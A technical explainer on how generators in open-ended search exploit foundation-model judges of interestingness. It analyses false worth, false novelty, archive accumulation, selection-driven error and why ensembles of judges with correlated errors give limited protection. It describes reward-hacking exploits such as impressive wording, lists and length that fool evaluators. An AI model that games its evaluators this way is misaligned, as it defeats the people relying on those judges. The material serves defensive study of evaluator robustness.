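# Guarding interestingness judges against exploitation in open-ended search

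## How a model judges interestingness in a search loop, and how it is exploited

Open-ended search is computer search meant to keep producing new and worthwhile items without a fixed final goal. The items may be training tasks for a robot, programs, stories, images or research ideas. The usual inspirations are biological evolution and human technology, which keep producing things that later things build on, without working towards a stated end point. Unlike an ordinary optimiser, which can stop once it has the shortest route or the strongest bridge, an open-ended search has no such stopping point. It therefore needs some other way to decide which items are worth keeping.

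Most systems of this sort have the same three parts. A *generator*, which may be a model or a mutation procedure, proposes a candidate. An *interestingness judge*, which some papers call a "model of interestingness", decides whether the candidate is new and worthwhile enough to keep. Accepted candidates are stored in an *archive*, which the generator uses to build later candidates and the judge uses to check novelty. In recent systems, the generator and the judge are both *foundation models*, large models trained on broad data, such as language models or models that handle both text and images.

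Designers want the judge to approve items with high *target quality*, the interestingness they have in mind. The judge's score only estimates target quality, which no one can measure directly. An *exploit* is any feature of an item that raises the score without raising target quality.

A formal definition of open-endedness shows why somebody has to supply the judgment of interestingness from outside. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) defines a system as open-ended for a given observer if its products are both novel and learnable. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's loss when predicting product number $T$ after seeing the first $t$. The products are novel if, for every $t$ and every $T>t$, some later $T'$ has a higher expected loss $\ell(t,T')$. They are learnable if a longer history always lowers the expected loss on a given product.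 A television showing pure static fails on novelty once the observer has learned the statistics of static. One that flips between unrelated channels keeps surprising the observer but fails on learnability, because earlier channels don't help predict later ones. Interestingness enters the definition only through the choice of $\ell$, which reflects the features of the products the observer cares to predict.

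### Why the judgment went to a foundation model

Researchers first tried to write that choice down as a formula that rewarded novelty, prediction error, or learning progress (the recent change in an agent's success rate on a task). *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) argues that such formulas kept producing pathologies. An agent rewarded for novelty can produce endless trivial solutions that differ only on the surface. An agent rewarded for learning progress can keep rearranging silverware into slightly new patterns, since each pattern is learnable. Both are cases of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

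Their alternative was to prompt a foundation model. Such models are trained on huge amounts of human writing, in which people often say what they find interesting or dull, so they may already have learned a usable notion of interestingness. Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. They mixed 15 tasks they regarded as interesting with 90 dull ones (numerical repeats, such as collecting two pieces of wood, or three, or ten) and 1,023 that the agent always failed. GPT-3 received a list of what the agent could already do and marked which other tasks were interesting. A task marked boring kept a thousandth of its sampling weight. The agent trained this way learned 14 of the 15 interesting tasks in the median run, compared with 9 for an agent guided by learning progress alone and 3 for one that sampled tasks uniformly.

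This is good evidence that the judge helps, but weak evidence that it is safe to optimise against. In Crafter, the researchers had written the whole task list in advance. No generator was producing tasks for GPT-3 to approve, so a wrong verdict only wasted some training time. Zhang and colleagues expect any judge to show pathologies once a system optimises against it, and give the example of a task generator fine-tuned to get its tasks judged interesting.

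Even without that pressure, judges of this kind are informative but make many errors. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, used Mathlib, a library of machine-checked mathematics whose contributors list the main results of each file. A 32-billion-parameter language model that read only the statements ranked a listed theorem above an unlisted one from the same subfield in about 76% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. A weighted sum of measurable features, such as proof length and the height of the tree of results below the theorem, did so in 78%, and the two combined did so in 81%. Hand-made features did better here than the argument for OMNI would suggest, but Gangloff fitted their weights to human choices, and nobody was searching for theorems that score well on them.

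There is also a dispute about what the judge should estimate. A foundation model imitates human taste, but *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) argues that what a person would want to learn next need not be what helps an artificial learner. If the designers want the agent to make progress, even a perfect imitation of human taste would leave some error in the score.

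### One cycle of OMNI-EPIC

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) dropped the fixed task list. Instead, language models invent tasks for a simulated robot and write each one as a program for a physics simulator. Nearly every step of the cycle below can introduce a bad judgment or pass one on.

1. The system picks a task at random from the archive and retrieves its closest relatives, up to five that an agent has learned and five that it failed to learn. It measures closeness with *embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers representing a text, program or image, so that similar items lie close together. If the judge let a bad task into the archive earlier, that task can now turn up among the examples.

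2. The generator, Claude 3 Opus, reads the examples and writes a description of the next task in plain English. Its prompt asks for something learnable and interesting, so a first judgment of interestingness happens here, inside the generator.

3. The same model turns the description into Python code: the simulated world, the reward, the conditions for ending an attempt, and a function that checks for success. If the code crashes, the model receives the error message and tries again, at most five times. Code that runs may still fail to match its description, and the judge then has to catch the mismatch.

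4. The judge, GPT-4o, compares the new task with its ten nearest neighbours in the archive and answers yes or no. This is where most of the risk sits. The prompt lists five grounds for calling a task interesting: it is novel, it is creative or surprising, it is fun to watch, it is not too easy, or it is useful according to humans. Any one of them suffices. Suppose the judge wrongly granted each ground 5% of the time, independently of the others. A worthless task would then pass about 23% of the time.

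5. An agent trains on the accepted task by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by the reward), starting from the skills of an agent that mastered the most similar earlier task. Training takes about an hour on two graphics processors. A *false positive*, meaning a candidate the judge accepts and should have rejected, costs at least that hour.

6. The success function from step 3 decides whether the agent has done what the task asked. It amounts to a second automatic judge, and the model that invented the task also wrote it. Fifty people who watched videos of the robot agreed with its verdicts 72.7% of the time.

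7. A learned task joins the archive as a stepping stone. A failed one goes back for revision, and if the agent still cannot learn it, it joins the archive labelled as a failure. Either way, a later cycle can retrieve it in step 1.

In one short run with real training, agents learned 16 tasks and failed at six, and the judge turned down a single task. A good generator would produce a rejection rate that low. So would a lenient judge, and the count cannot tell the two apart. (One of the system's own progress measures also relied on a foundation model's opinion of what was interesting.)

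*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) describes a system that uses the same kind of gate when inventing test tasks for language models. Its judge reads each new task alongside the task's three nearest neighbours and answers yes or no. With three neighbours instead of ten, the judge has fewer earlier tasks that could reveal a repeated idea.

### False worth, false novelty and accumulation

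A candidate has *false worth* when its score reflects value it lacks. The most obvious cause is impressive wording. For example, a task description can present "push the box" in terms of rescue missions and dynamic coordination. The judge in step 4 sees only the text and the code, because no agent has attempted the task yet.

In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023) present QDAIF, a method that evolves short pieces of creative writing using a language model's scores. For comparison, they also ran the search with a cruder scorer, which rewarded texts whose embedding was close to that of a short query describing the wanted text. The search exploited this scorer, and the top-scoring texts ended up very similar to the query itself, a one-line description of an opinion piece about vegetables, with hardly any opinion in them. A prompted language model is harder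 to exploit than an embedding distance, but its exploits will probably be harder to spot.

*False novelty* is an old idea presented as new. Simple rewording may not be enough to fool a judge. Zhang and colleagues added synonyms to one version of their Crafter task list, such as "gather wood" alongside "collect wood", and OMNI still clearly beat the baselines. But when language models rated the novelty of research ideas on a five-point scale in the benchmark behind *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026), no model correctly identified a single idea in the lowest category. They mostly gave ratings of 3 and 4. A judge that rates this way is a poor guard against repetition because it doesn't recognise the least novel ideas.

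Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, paired conference submissions that reviewers agreed were original with either submissions whose originality reviewers disputed or ideas from a simple generator. Adding to the prompt that reviewers had found one idea in the pair novel and the other not could reverse a judge's verdict on more than half of the same pairs. Pairwise judgments were also more brittle when the pairs included generated ideas, as they do in a search loop.

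In the most relevant test, the researchers rewrote every idea as a short plan with a purpose and a mechanism, keeping the content fixed. On the set with generated ideas, two of the six judges lost about six and eight points of macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives both classes equal weight. The other four showed no statistically significant change. The researchers did not search for the presentation that a judge rates highest, but a search loop might find it by accident and would then keep it.

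*Accumulation* happens when an accepted exploit becomes the parent of later candidates. It comes from the loop, unlike false worth and false novelty, which belong to a single item. In QDAIF, for example, the archive is a grid with one cell for each kind of text (such as a horror story with a happy ending), and each cell holds one text. The search picks a stored text at random and puts it into the generator's prompt as an example for the next one. A new text replaces the one in its cell only if it scores higher. A text that reached a near-perfect score through some trick of phrasing is therefore very hard to remove, because even a better story is rejected if its score is slightly lower. As long as the text stays in the archive, it can be picked for the prompt, and later texts can copy the trick. OMNI-EPIC's archive only grows, so a bad task stays available as an example for the rest of the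 run.

### Why selection magnifies error

Suppose the judge gives candidate $i$ the score

$$s_i = q_i + e_i,$$

where $q_i$ is its target quality and $e_i$ is the judge's error. Let the errors average zero, so that the judge is neither generous nor harsh on the whole. The generator makes $K$ candidates and the search keeps the one with the highest score. The winner's error does not average zero, because a candidate that happened to be overrated had a better chance of winning. The larger $K$ is, the greater the *selection pressure*, meaning how hard the search pushes on the judge's score.

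How large can the winner's error get? It cannot exceed the largest of the $K$ errors, so a bound on the expected maximum is enough. Assume that the tails of the error are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. In precise terms, $\mathbb{E}[\exp(t e_i)] \le \exp(t^2\sigma^2/2)$ for every $t>0$. Write $M$ for the largest error. Then

$$\exp(t\,\mathbb{E}[M]) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[\exp(tM)] \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}[\exp(t e_i)] \;\le\; K\exp(t^2\sigma^2/2).$$

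The first inequality is Jensen's. The second holds because the largest of several positive numbers is at most their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives $\mathbb{E}[M] \le \ln K/t + t\sigma^2/2$, and the right-hand side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2\ln K}/\sigma$. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}[e_{\text{winner}}] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[M] \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\ln K}.$$

The bound is about $2.6\sigma$ for $K=32$ and about $3.7\sigma$ for $K=1{,}000$. On a ten-point scale with $\sigma=1$, even an unbiased judge could overrate the winner among a thousand candidates by up to 3.7 points on average. If the errors are independent and normal and all candidates are equally good, the winner's expected error is close to the bound, at about $2.1\sigma$ for $K=32$ and $3.2\sigma$ for $K=1{,}000$.

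When the candidates differ in quality, some of the winner's lead is real. If quality also follows a normal distribution, independent of the error, with standard deviation $\tau$, the winner's expected lead in score divides between quality and error in the ratio $\tau^2:\sigma^2$. With $\tau=\sigma$, half of the lead is real. If the candidates vary in quality only a third as much as the judge's errors do, nine tenths of the lead is error. The second case is a concern because a capable generator may well produce candidates of roughly equal merit, and the judge's errors would then mostly determine which one wins.

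OMNI-EPIC has a version of the same problem, even though it does not rank candidates, because it discards a rejected task and generates another. If a judge passes a worthless task 5% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the probability that at least one of 32 worthless tasks gets through is 81%.

Everything above depends on the assumption about tails. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that, in general, Goodhart's law has only a weak effect when the gap between measure and goal is normally distributed, but the measure can become negatively correlated with the goal when the gap follows a power law. Simulations in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) are consistent with this. The winner's true value kept rising as the number of candidates grew to 65,536 when errors were normal, but never rose significantly above zero when errors came from the very heavy-tailed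 Lévy distribution.

*Whether or Where?* (2026) locates the change more precisely, using Student's t distribution, whose tails get heavier as its degrees of freedom fall. Quality rose steadily with the number of candidates at 30 degrees of freedom, but rose and then fell at six or fewer. In one of the failing set-ups the scorer had a rank accuracy of 0.828, so quality can collapse under selection even when the scorer's average accuracy is respectable.

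Whether an interestingness judge's errors are heavy-tailed is an empirical question, but exploits are a reason to suspect they are. A rare phrasing that earns the maximum score regardless of content is the kind of error that makes a tail heavy. If scores and target quality share a fixed scale, errors are limited in size, so the bound holds for a large enough $\sigma$. But that $\sigma$ may be as large as half the range of possible errors, in which case the bound guarantees very little.

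Real scorers do show the downturn. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small language model write up to 512 answers to each grade-school maths problem and kept the answer that a reward model (a model trained to score responses) rated highest. Accuracy peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% at 512 answers. On harder reasoning problems, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. The selection step is the one analysed above, so the pattern may well carry over to interestingness judges, though not necessarily with a drop of the same size. A drop would also be harder to notice in open-ended search because there is no answer key.

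The bound also covers only a single round of selection. Suppose each new candidate inherits its parent's full error and adds a new error with the same tails. Each round can then increase the expected error by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln K}$, so ten rounds of 32 candidates can raise it to $26\sigma$. If the same 320 candidates were drawn in a single round, it would be at most $3.4\sigma$. Full inheritance is a worst case, and a score with a ceiling stops the growth sooner, but the gap between these figures is still a strong reason to treat an archive as a hazard in its own right.

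### Proposed remedies and where the evidence comes from

Bradley and colleagues suspected that something like this had happened in QDAIF because their human raters broadly agreed with the judge, but the correlation dropped among texts it had scored between 0.995 and 1. For future work, they suggested using an ensemble of different models, in the hope that their blind spots would be uncorrelated, and fine-tuning a judge on human feedback to detect texts that exploit it. Zhang and colleagues had already proposed updating the judge with human evaluations as often as necessary.

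Few experiments have since tested these defences inside open-ended search, and the same is true of separating the generator from the evaluator or checking novelty by embedding distance. Much of the evidence comes from neighbouring fields, such as reinforcement learning against language-model judges. There, training changes the generator to raise its score, which can put much more optimization pressure on the judge than picking the best of a few dozen candidates.

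Studies of judge panels usually involve no such pressure, but they can measure *shared error*, a mistake that several judges make on the same candidate, so that averaging their scores does not remove it. Researchers can use shared error to estimate the *effective number of judges*, which is the number of independent judges that would provide as much information as the correlated panel. Work on evolved images does run a search loop, but it searches for pictures instead of tasks or ideas. In all of these settings, the scores that guided the search are poor evidence of its success. Scores from people are more trustworthy, as are scores from a *held-out judge*, which researchers use only to measure results and not to guide the search.

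## Ensembles of different judge models

An exploit that works on one judge may fail on another. If GPT-4o accepts a dull task because its description mentions a rescue mission, Claude or Gemini might still reject it. In an ensemble, or panel, of judges, several foundation models judge each candidate, and the search acts on their combined verdict. The QDAIF paper proposed an ensemble in the hope that different models would have different blind spots. Researchers have since measured how much judges' blind spots differ, and the results are fairly discouraging.

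### Putting the scores together

Two judges can rank a set of stories identically and still use a ten-point scale differently. Suppose one spreads its scores from 1 to 10 while the other stays between 6 and 8. In a plain average, the first judge's scores would determine nearly every close comparison. If the search instead used the lowest score, a judge that gives everything low scores would determine the result.

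Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, therefore convert each judge's raw score $s_j$ to a common scale,

$$r_j = \frac{s_j - \mu_j}{\tau_j},$$

where $\mu_j$ corrects for the judge's general harshness or generosity and $\tau_j$ for the spread of its scores. Both numbers come from calibration items that the search never touches. The formula assumes that a judge's points are evenly spaced. If the step from 8 to 9 means more than the step from 5 to 6, designers have to fit each judge's scores to a shared set of items of known quality, which is hard to come by for interestingness.

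Once the scores are comparable, the simplest rule is to take their mean. The minimum is stricter, because a single low score sinks a candidate. A majority vote turns each score into a yes or no and accepts the candidate if more than half the judges say yes. The last common rule subtracts a disagreement penalty from the mean, usually some multiple of the standard deviation of the judges' scores. Here is how the rules treat three candidates, with a score of 5 or more counting as a yes and a penalty of one standard deviation:

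| Scores from three judges | Mean | Minimum | Yes votes | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 6.0 |
| 9, 9, 3 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 4.2 |
| 9, 3, 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2.2 |

A search that keeps the highest mean would choose the second candidate, while one that uses the minimum or the penalty would choose the first. A majority vote would accept both. Voting is the natural choice for a judge like OMNI-EPIC's, which answers only yes or no.

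### What averaging removes

Part of a judge's error is noise. *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard* (2025) describes a search for new bijections (rules that pair off the members of two sets) using OpenEvolve, a system that evolves programs. A language model scored how meaningful each program was, but its scores were inconsistent. Candidates that had scored high by chance disrupted the search when the scores were weighted heavily, and pathological programs went unpunished when the weight was low. Averaging across judges should reduce this kind of error, and even averaging repeated scores from the same judge would remove some of it.

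The same search also produced long, elaborate definitions that looked promising but turned out to be nonsense when someone tried to build an example. If every judge on a panel rates such definitions highly, averaging their scores won't help.

The two kinds of error can be separated with a little algebra. Let $J$ judges make errors $e_1,\dots,e_J$ on a candidate. Each error has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between the errors of two judges is $\rho$. The panel's error is the mean, $\bar e$. Its variance contains $J$ variances and $J(J-1)$ covariances, so

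$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\frac{J\sigma^2+J(J-1)\rho\sigma^2}{J^2}=\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\rho\,\frac{J-1}{J}\right).$$

The first term shrinks as the panel grows. The second approaches $\rho\sigma^2$ and stays there however many judges join. With independent judges the variance would be $\sigma^2/J$, so the effective number of judges is

$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho},$$

which can never exceed $1/\rho$ when $\rho$ is positive.

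Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine language models. That gives $9/(1+8\times0.391)=2.18$ effective judges.

To see what this means for a search, replace $\sigma$ in the single-judge selection bound with $\sigma/\sqrt{J_{\text{eff}}}$. Afrin and Shihab prove that the bound still holds if the judges' errors jointly have tails no heavier than normal ones. The winner's expected error is then at most

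$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln K}{J_{\text{eff}}}}=\sigma\sqrt{2\ln K^{1/J_{\text{eff}}}}.$$

For $K=1{,}000$ and $J_{\text{eff}}=2.18$, $K^{1/J_{\text{eff}}}$ is about 24, so nine such judges facing 1,000 candidates are about as exposed as one judge facing 24. The improvement in units of score is more modest, because the bound grows so slowly with $K$. It falls only from $3.7\sigma$ to $2.5\sigma$, whereas nine independent judges would have brought it down to $1.2\sigma$.

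Votes behave in much the same way. The judge in the earlier example wrongly passes 5% of worthless tasks, so it lets through at least one of 32 in 81% of cases. If five such judges made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would cut that 81% to about 4%. If instead 1% of worthless tasks get past every judge and the remaining mistakes are independent, each judge still passes 5%, and the correlation between two judges is only about 0.19. But the chance that at least one worthless task gets through rises to 29%, nearly all of it due to the shared 1%.

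Kohli's 0.391 comes from language-inference questions, and the figure for interestingness could be higher or lower. The 0.391 is also an average over ordinary items, whereas a search selects for the items with the most inflated scores. The judges may err together on those items more often than the average suggests.

### How correlated real judges are

Kohli tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, on 1,000 questions from each of three language-inference datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or leaves it open. In AlphaNLI, the judge picks which of two hypotheses better explains a situation. A hundred people had labelled each question, and their majority answer counted as correct. The effective number of judges was 2.18 on MNLI, 2.35 on SNLI and 2.48 on AlphaNLI.

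Kohli then simulated judges with the same error rates as the real ones on easy, medium and hard questions, but with independent mistakes. The real majority vote fell short of the simulated one by 22 percentage points on MNLI, 14 on SNLI and 8 on AlphaNLI. On MNLI, all nine real judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, while nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

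The panel also scored only slightly higher than its best member on MNLI (72.0%, against 71.8% for Qwen3-32B alone), and it scored lower than the best judge on SNLI (77.7% against 84.2%) and AlphaNLI (88.7% against 91.2%). But Kohli needed the correct answers to identify the best judge. A designer who has no answer key for interestingness can't do that, so a panel is still a reasonable way to avoid relying on a bad judge.

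The effective number was still only 2.67 on the 179 MNLI questions where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, so human disagreement about the questions does not fully explain why it is low. Asking the judges to reason step by step made the problem worse, raising the correlation to 0.456.

Choosing judges from different companies helped less than one might expect. Kohli's three most correlated pairs all combined models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation (0.60). Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same with newer models on RewardBench, a benchmark where the judge picks the better of two answers. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

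Small open-weight models make different mistakes from frontier models, with an average correlation of just 0.07 between the two groups. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six frontier ones, the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8. This number alone is a poor basis for choosing a panel because the formula compares a panel with its own average member. A panel of ten judges built from small models had an effective number of 3.75, but its majority vote was right only 60% of the time, with ties counted as wrong. The three frontier judges had an effective number of 1.4 and were right 93% of the time. The mixed panel came close to them on RewardBench (91.5%) and did slightly better on a safety dataset (71.3% to 68.0%), so there is some case for mixing.

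Correlated votes can also mislead researchers who use a panel to compare two versions of a system. In resampled sets of 100 RewardBench pairs on one topic, a test that treated all ten judges' votes as independent found a significant difference 79% of the time, compared with 52% for a test that treated each pair as one observation.

All this evidence concerns questions with a right answer or an agreed preference. The closest evidence on interestingness comes from Gangloff, who had two language models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, rate how significant mathematicians would find a theorem. Their ratings agreed closely, so the second model added little to the first, though this doesn't prove they shared errors, because both could be right. Adding measurable features of the theorem and its proof to a judge that had already read the proof raised the share of correctly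 ranked pairs by 1.4 to 4.1 percentage points. A panel might gain more from a different kind of scorer than from another language model, although a search could learn to exploit hand-made features too.

### Panels under optimisation pressure

In the measurements so far, nobody was trying to raise the judges' scores. The finding that ensembles reduce exploitation without ending it goes back to *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), which studied reward models. The researchers pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each copy five times on human preferences. This let them compare ensembles of five models pretrained separately with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

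In one test, a single reward model or a panel of them picked the best of many candidate summaries, and a larger held-out model compared the pick with an ordinary output. The held-out model preferred the pick 85.3% of the time for a single reward model, 87.3% for a panel whose members shared the same pretraining, and 90% for a panel whose members were pretrained separately. Under reinforcement learning, which optimizes more strongly against the reward, the held-out score sometimes fell while the training score kept rising. This happened most often with single models and least often with separately pretrained panels.

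Eisenstein and colleagues then examined the trained models' outputs. In the preference data for a chat assistant, about 8% of answers were lists, and people had preferred and rejected lists equally often. After training against the panel, about half of the answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length when models were trained for quality, but became short and dropped their numbers when models were trained for factual accuracy. Every member of the panel rewarded these changes. The researchers think the panel's models all extrapolate in the same wrong way once the outputs are far enough from their training data.

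These reward models were trained on the same preference data, so they probably had more in common than prompted judges from different companies would. But the exploits they shared were length and format, which an interestingness judge might well reward too. A search that keeps only high scorers could drift towards these exploits even if the generator isn't trained.

Afrin and Shihab tested a setup closer to the selection step of a search. A small language model wrote up to 32 answers to each of 320 grade-school maths problems, and panels drawn from five reward models picked one answer to each problem. They set aside 120 problems for the final comparison and used the answer key to measure quality. Compared with the average single judge, the panel of all five overstated the winner's score by 0.107 less on the common scale. The panel also picked a correct answer more often, but only by 2.8 percentage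 points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8).

The panel made the scores more accurate but didn't improve the selected items much. With the plain mean, the selected answer was correct for 10% of the problems, compared with about 37% for a perfect selector.

Afrin and Shihab compared averaging the judges' scores with five alternatives: taking the minimum, penalizing disagreement, modeling the correlations between judges in two different ways, and using only the judge that had done best on separate calibration problems. None selected significantly better or worse answers than averaging did. However, the generator solved only 3% of the problems on an average attempt, so the test could easily have missed a modest difference.

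Still, other results also suggest that the mean or a simple majority is good enough for most panels. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the minimum did worse overall, while the mean was best or close to it in most comparisons. Kohli tried to close the gap to independent voting with more sophisticated weighting, even using the correct answers to set the weights, but the stable methods closed at most 11% of it. Hossain and colleagues trained a selector to choose the best voting rule for each dataset, and it chose the plain majority on all eight outside datasets.

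Archives are another reason to be careful about applying the bound to open-ended search. Afrin and Shihab extend the bound to searches that depend on earlier scores, but only if the panel's errors still average zero given the search's history. An archive probably breaks this condition, because the descendants of an accepted exploit start out with errors above zero.

### Disagreement as a warning

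When judges disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, but their agreement doesn't show that a candidate is safe. If five judges all give a story a 9, it may deserve a 9, or it may deserve a 4, with every judge 5 points too high. The scores are identical in both cases, so the cases can't be distinguished using the scores alone.

Afrin and Shihab prove this in general. Each score is the quality plus that judge's error, $r_j=q+e_j$. Adding any amount $h$ to the quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged, so only information from outside the panel can reveal $h$.

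Disagreement can even fall as the danger rises. If $D$ is the average squared distance of the judges' scores from their mean, and the judges have no separate biases left after calibration, then

$$\mathbb{E}[D]=\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho).$$

Expected disagreement and the variance of the mean error sum to exactly $\sigma^2$. For judges of a given accuracy, any drop in expected disagreement therefore raises the variance of the mean error by the same amount. With nine judges and $\rho=0.391$, expected disagreement is $0.54\sigma^2$ and the variance of the mean error is $0.46\sigma^2$. At $\rho=0.9$, expected disagreement drops to $0.09\sigma^2$ and the variance of the mean error roughly doubles to $0.91\sigma^2$.

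In practice, disagreement between judges carries some information. On Kohli's MNLI questions, the majority was right 90.9% of the time when all nine judges agreed and 63.1% of the time when they didn't. But unanimous verdicts were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if the judges had been independent. A split vote is a good reason to examine a candidate more closely, but unanimity is a poor reason to stop checking, particularly when the search may have selected the candidate because it exploits all the judges at once.

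*JuryProbe* (2026) measures how often judges that work without references accept the same corrupted facts, and it checks acceptances with a high risk of false consensus against evidence. An interestingness panel could do the same for the factual part of its verdict, such as whether a supposedly new idea already exists, but there is no reference for checking whether an idea is worthwhile.

Disagreement between judges has not proved a reliable way to choose training examples either. Afrin and Shihab trained one model on the prompts where judges disagreed most and another on randomly chosen prompts. A held-out judge scored the first model 0.023 higher on average, but the 95% interval, based on three training runs per method, was −0.023 to 0.069.

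Afrin and Shihab derive a way to certify that a panel's shared error is small. It uses pairs of candidates for the same prompt and two outside measures of quality whose errors are unrelated to each other and to the panel's. In their maths test, these measures were the answer key and a held-out reward model. With 80 pairs, the guarantee was no better than the limits of the scale already implied. The estimated error variance was about 0.017, but the allowance for sampling uncertainty was 0.61. Reducing that allowance to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs. For interestingness, at least one outside measure would presumably have to be human labels, so a certificate at this scale looks impractical for most projects.

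### When the whole panel rejects the same kind of item

An exploit works on an ensemble when the judges wrongly accept the same item. The judges can also wrongly reject the same item, which can do as much damage and is harder to notice because the search discards what they reject.

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, used reinforcement learning to teach models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". A language-model judge decided which answers to reward. Lenient judges rewarded many wrong answers, so the researchers raised the judge's threshold. At the strictest setting, the judge accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers.

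Among the 750 training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state, such as Yugoslavia. The Llama model answered 12 of them correctly, but a strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the model was given new questions about former-state capitals, and it said "I don't know" to 98% of the ones it had known before. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused, so it hadn't forgotten the answers.

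A jury would be a good defence here if the judges' errors were independent. Yue and Vance combined five judges by majority vote and set the jury to the same strictness. It rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct answers, depending on which model had written them, and the two trained models then refused to give 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they could name before training. Individual judges had caused losses of about the same size. In a comparison of four of the judges, when any one rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76 to 88% of the time.

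Oddly, the jury was better than its members at telling right answers from wrong ones. It ranked a right answer above a wrong one 96% of the time for one model's answers, compared with 90 to 94% for the individual judges. But its remaining mistakes happened to fall in the same category. A looser jury rejected only two to four of the twelve answers, but Yue and Vance did not train a model with it, so nobody knows whether it would have preserved the category.

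Another of their measurements suggests that a panel may remove the less harmful errors. They compared how strongly a judge's mistaken rewards affected the trained model on new questions and on the training questions. When a single judge rewarded a wrong answer, the effect on new questions was 9% as large as on the training questions. When the judges rewarded a wrong answer in common, it was 26% as large. Voting filters out the individual mistakes but keeps the shared ones, which carried over more to new questions.

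These were short factual questions, and training changed the generator itself. In a search with a fixed generator, a kind of item would be lost because the panel keeps rejecting it, so it never enters the archive or becomes a parent. The number of accepted items might not fall, so that count could miss the loss, just as accuracy and the overall refusal rate did not reveal the missing capitals.

### What a panel does to unusual work

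The panels described above judged chat replies, summaries, and answers to factual and maths questions, so we can only infer how they would judge work that doesn't resemble existing good work.

Combining judges that share a bias against unusual items can amplify that bias. Suppose a judge accepts a good conventional item 90% of the time and an equally good but unusual one 30% of the time, and that five such judges decide independently. A majority vote accepts the conventional item 99% of the time and the unusual one 16% of the time. Requiring unanimity lowers these rates to 59% and 0.2%. The ratio between the two acceptance rates therefore rises from three to one with a single judge to about six to one under majority voting and more than two hundred to one under unanimity. Taking the minimum score has the same effect as requiring unanimity, because one low score is enough to reject an item.

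Accepting anything that at least one judge passes would let in 83% of the unusual items. But if each judge passes 5% of worthless items, 23% of those would get in too. A candidate with scores of 9, 3 and 3 might be an exploit that works on one judge or a good idea that only one judge scored correctly, and the scores don't show which.

Gangloff's theorem study offers some indirect, mixed evidence. The language-model judge did better than measurable features only on curated lists of theorems, which Gangloff attributes to its knowledge of the canon, meaning results that people teach, survey and list as landmarks. A panel of such judges would presumably be weakest on work outside any canon. The study also found that individual mathematicians have stable tastes, which averaging would tend to hide.

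Those personal tastes were small, however. When a single set of weights was used for the people who write a formal library, the curators of theorem lists and the wider community that names theorems, it kept 91% to 99% of the above-chance signal that each group's own weights provided. If tastes in other fields are as widely shared, the mean loses little by ignoring minority tastes. But all of these theorems were already in a library, so the result covers only work that mathematicians had found worth including.

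A strict rule such as taking the minimum score looks like a bad default for open-ended search. It showed no clear advantage over the mean in the experiments, and its harshest penalties would probably fall on the items the search is meant to find. If few enough candidates have one very high score and several low ones, it is better for a person to review them than for a rule to decide.

### The cost in judge calls

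A panel of $J$ judges needs $J$ calls per candidate, but its protection levels off quickly as $J$ grows. The table applies the formulas above to 1,000 candidates with $\rho=0.391$. The last column gives the number of candidates at which a single judge would have the same bound.

| Judges | Judge calls | Effective number | Bound on the winner's expected error | Equivalent candidates for one judge |
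|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 3.7σ | 1,000 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1.44 | 3.1σ | 122 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 1.68 | 2.9σ | 61 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 1.95 | 2.7σ | 35 |
| 9 | 9,000 | 2.18 | 2.5σ | 24 |

Adding a second judge lowers the bound about half as much as adding all eight extra judges. Going from five judges to nine requires 4,000 more calls and lowers the bound by less than $0.2\sigma$.

Whether the extra calls matter depends on how much compute the rest of the search uses. In OMNI-EPIC, a false positive wastes at least an hour of training, so a few more judge calls are worthwhile if they prevent even an occasional false positive. In a search over short texts, judging takes up a large part of the total compute, and using five judges could multiply the compute for the whole run several times.

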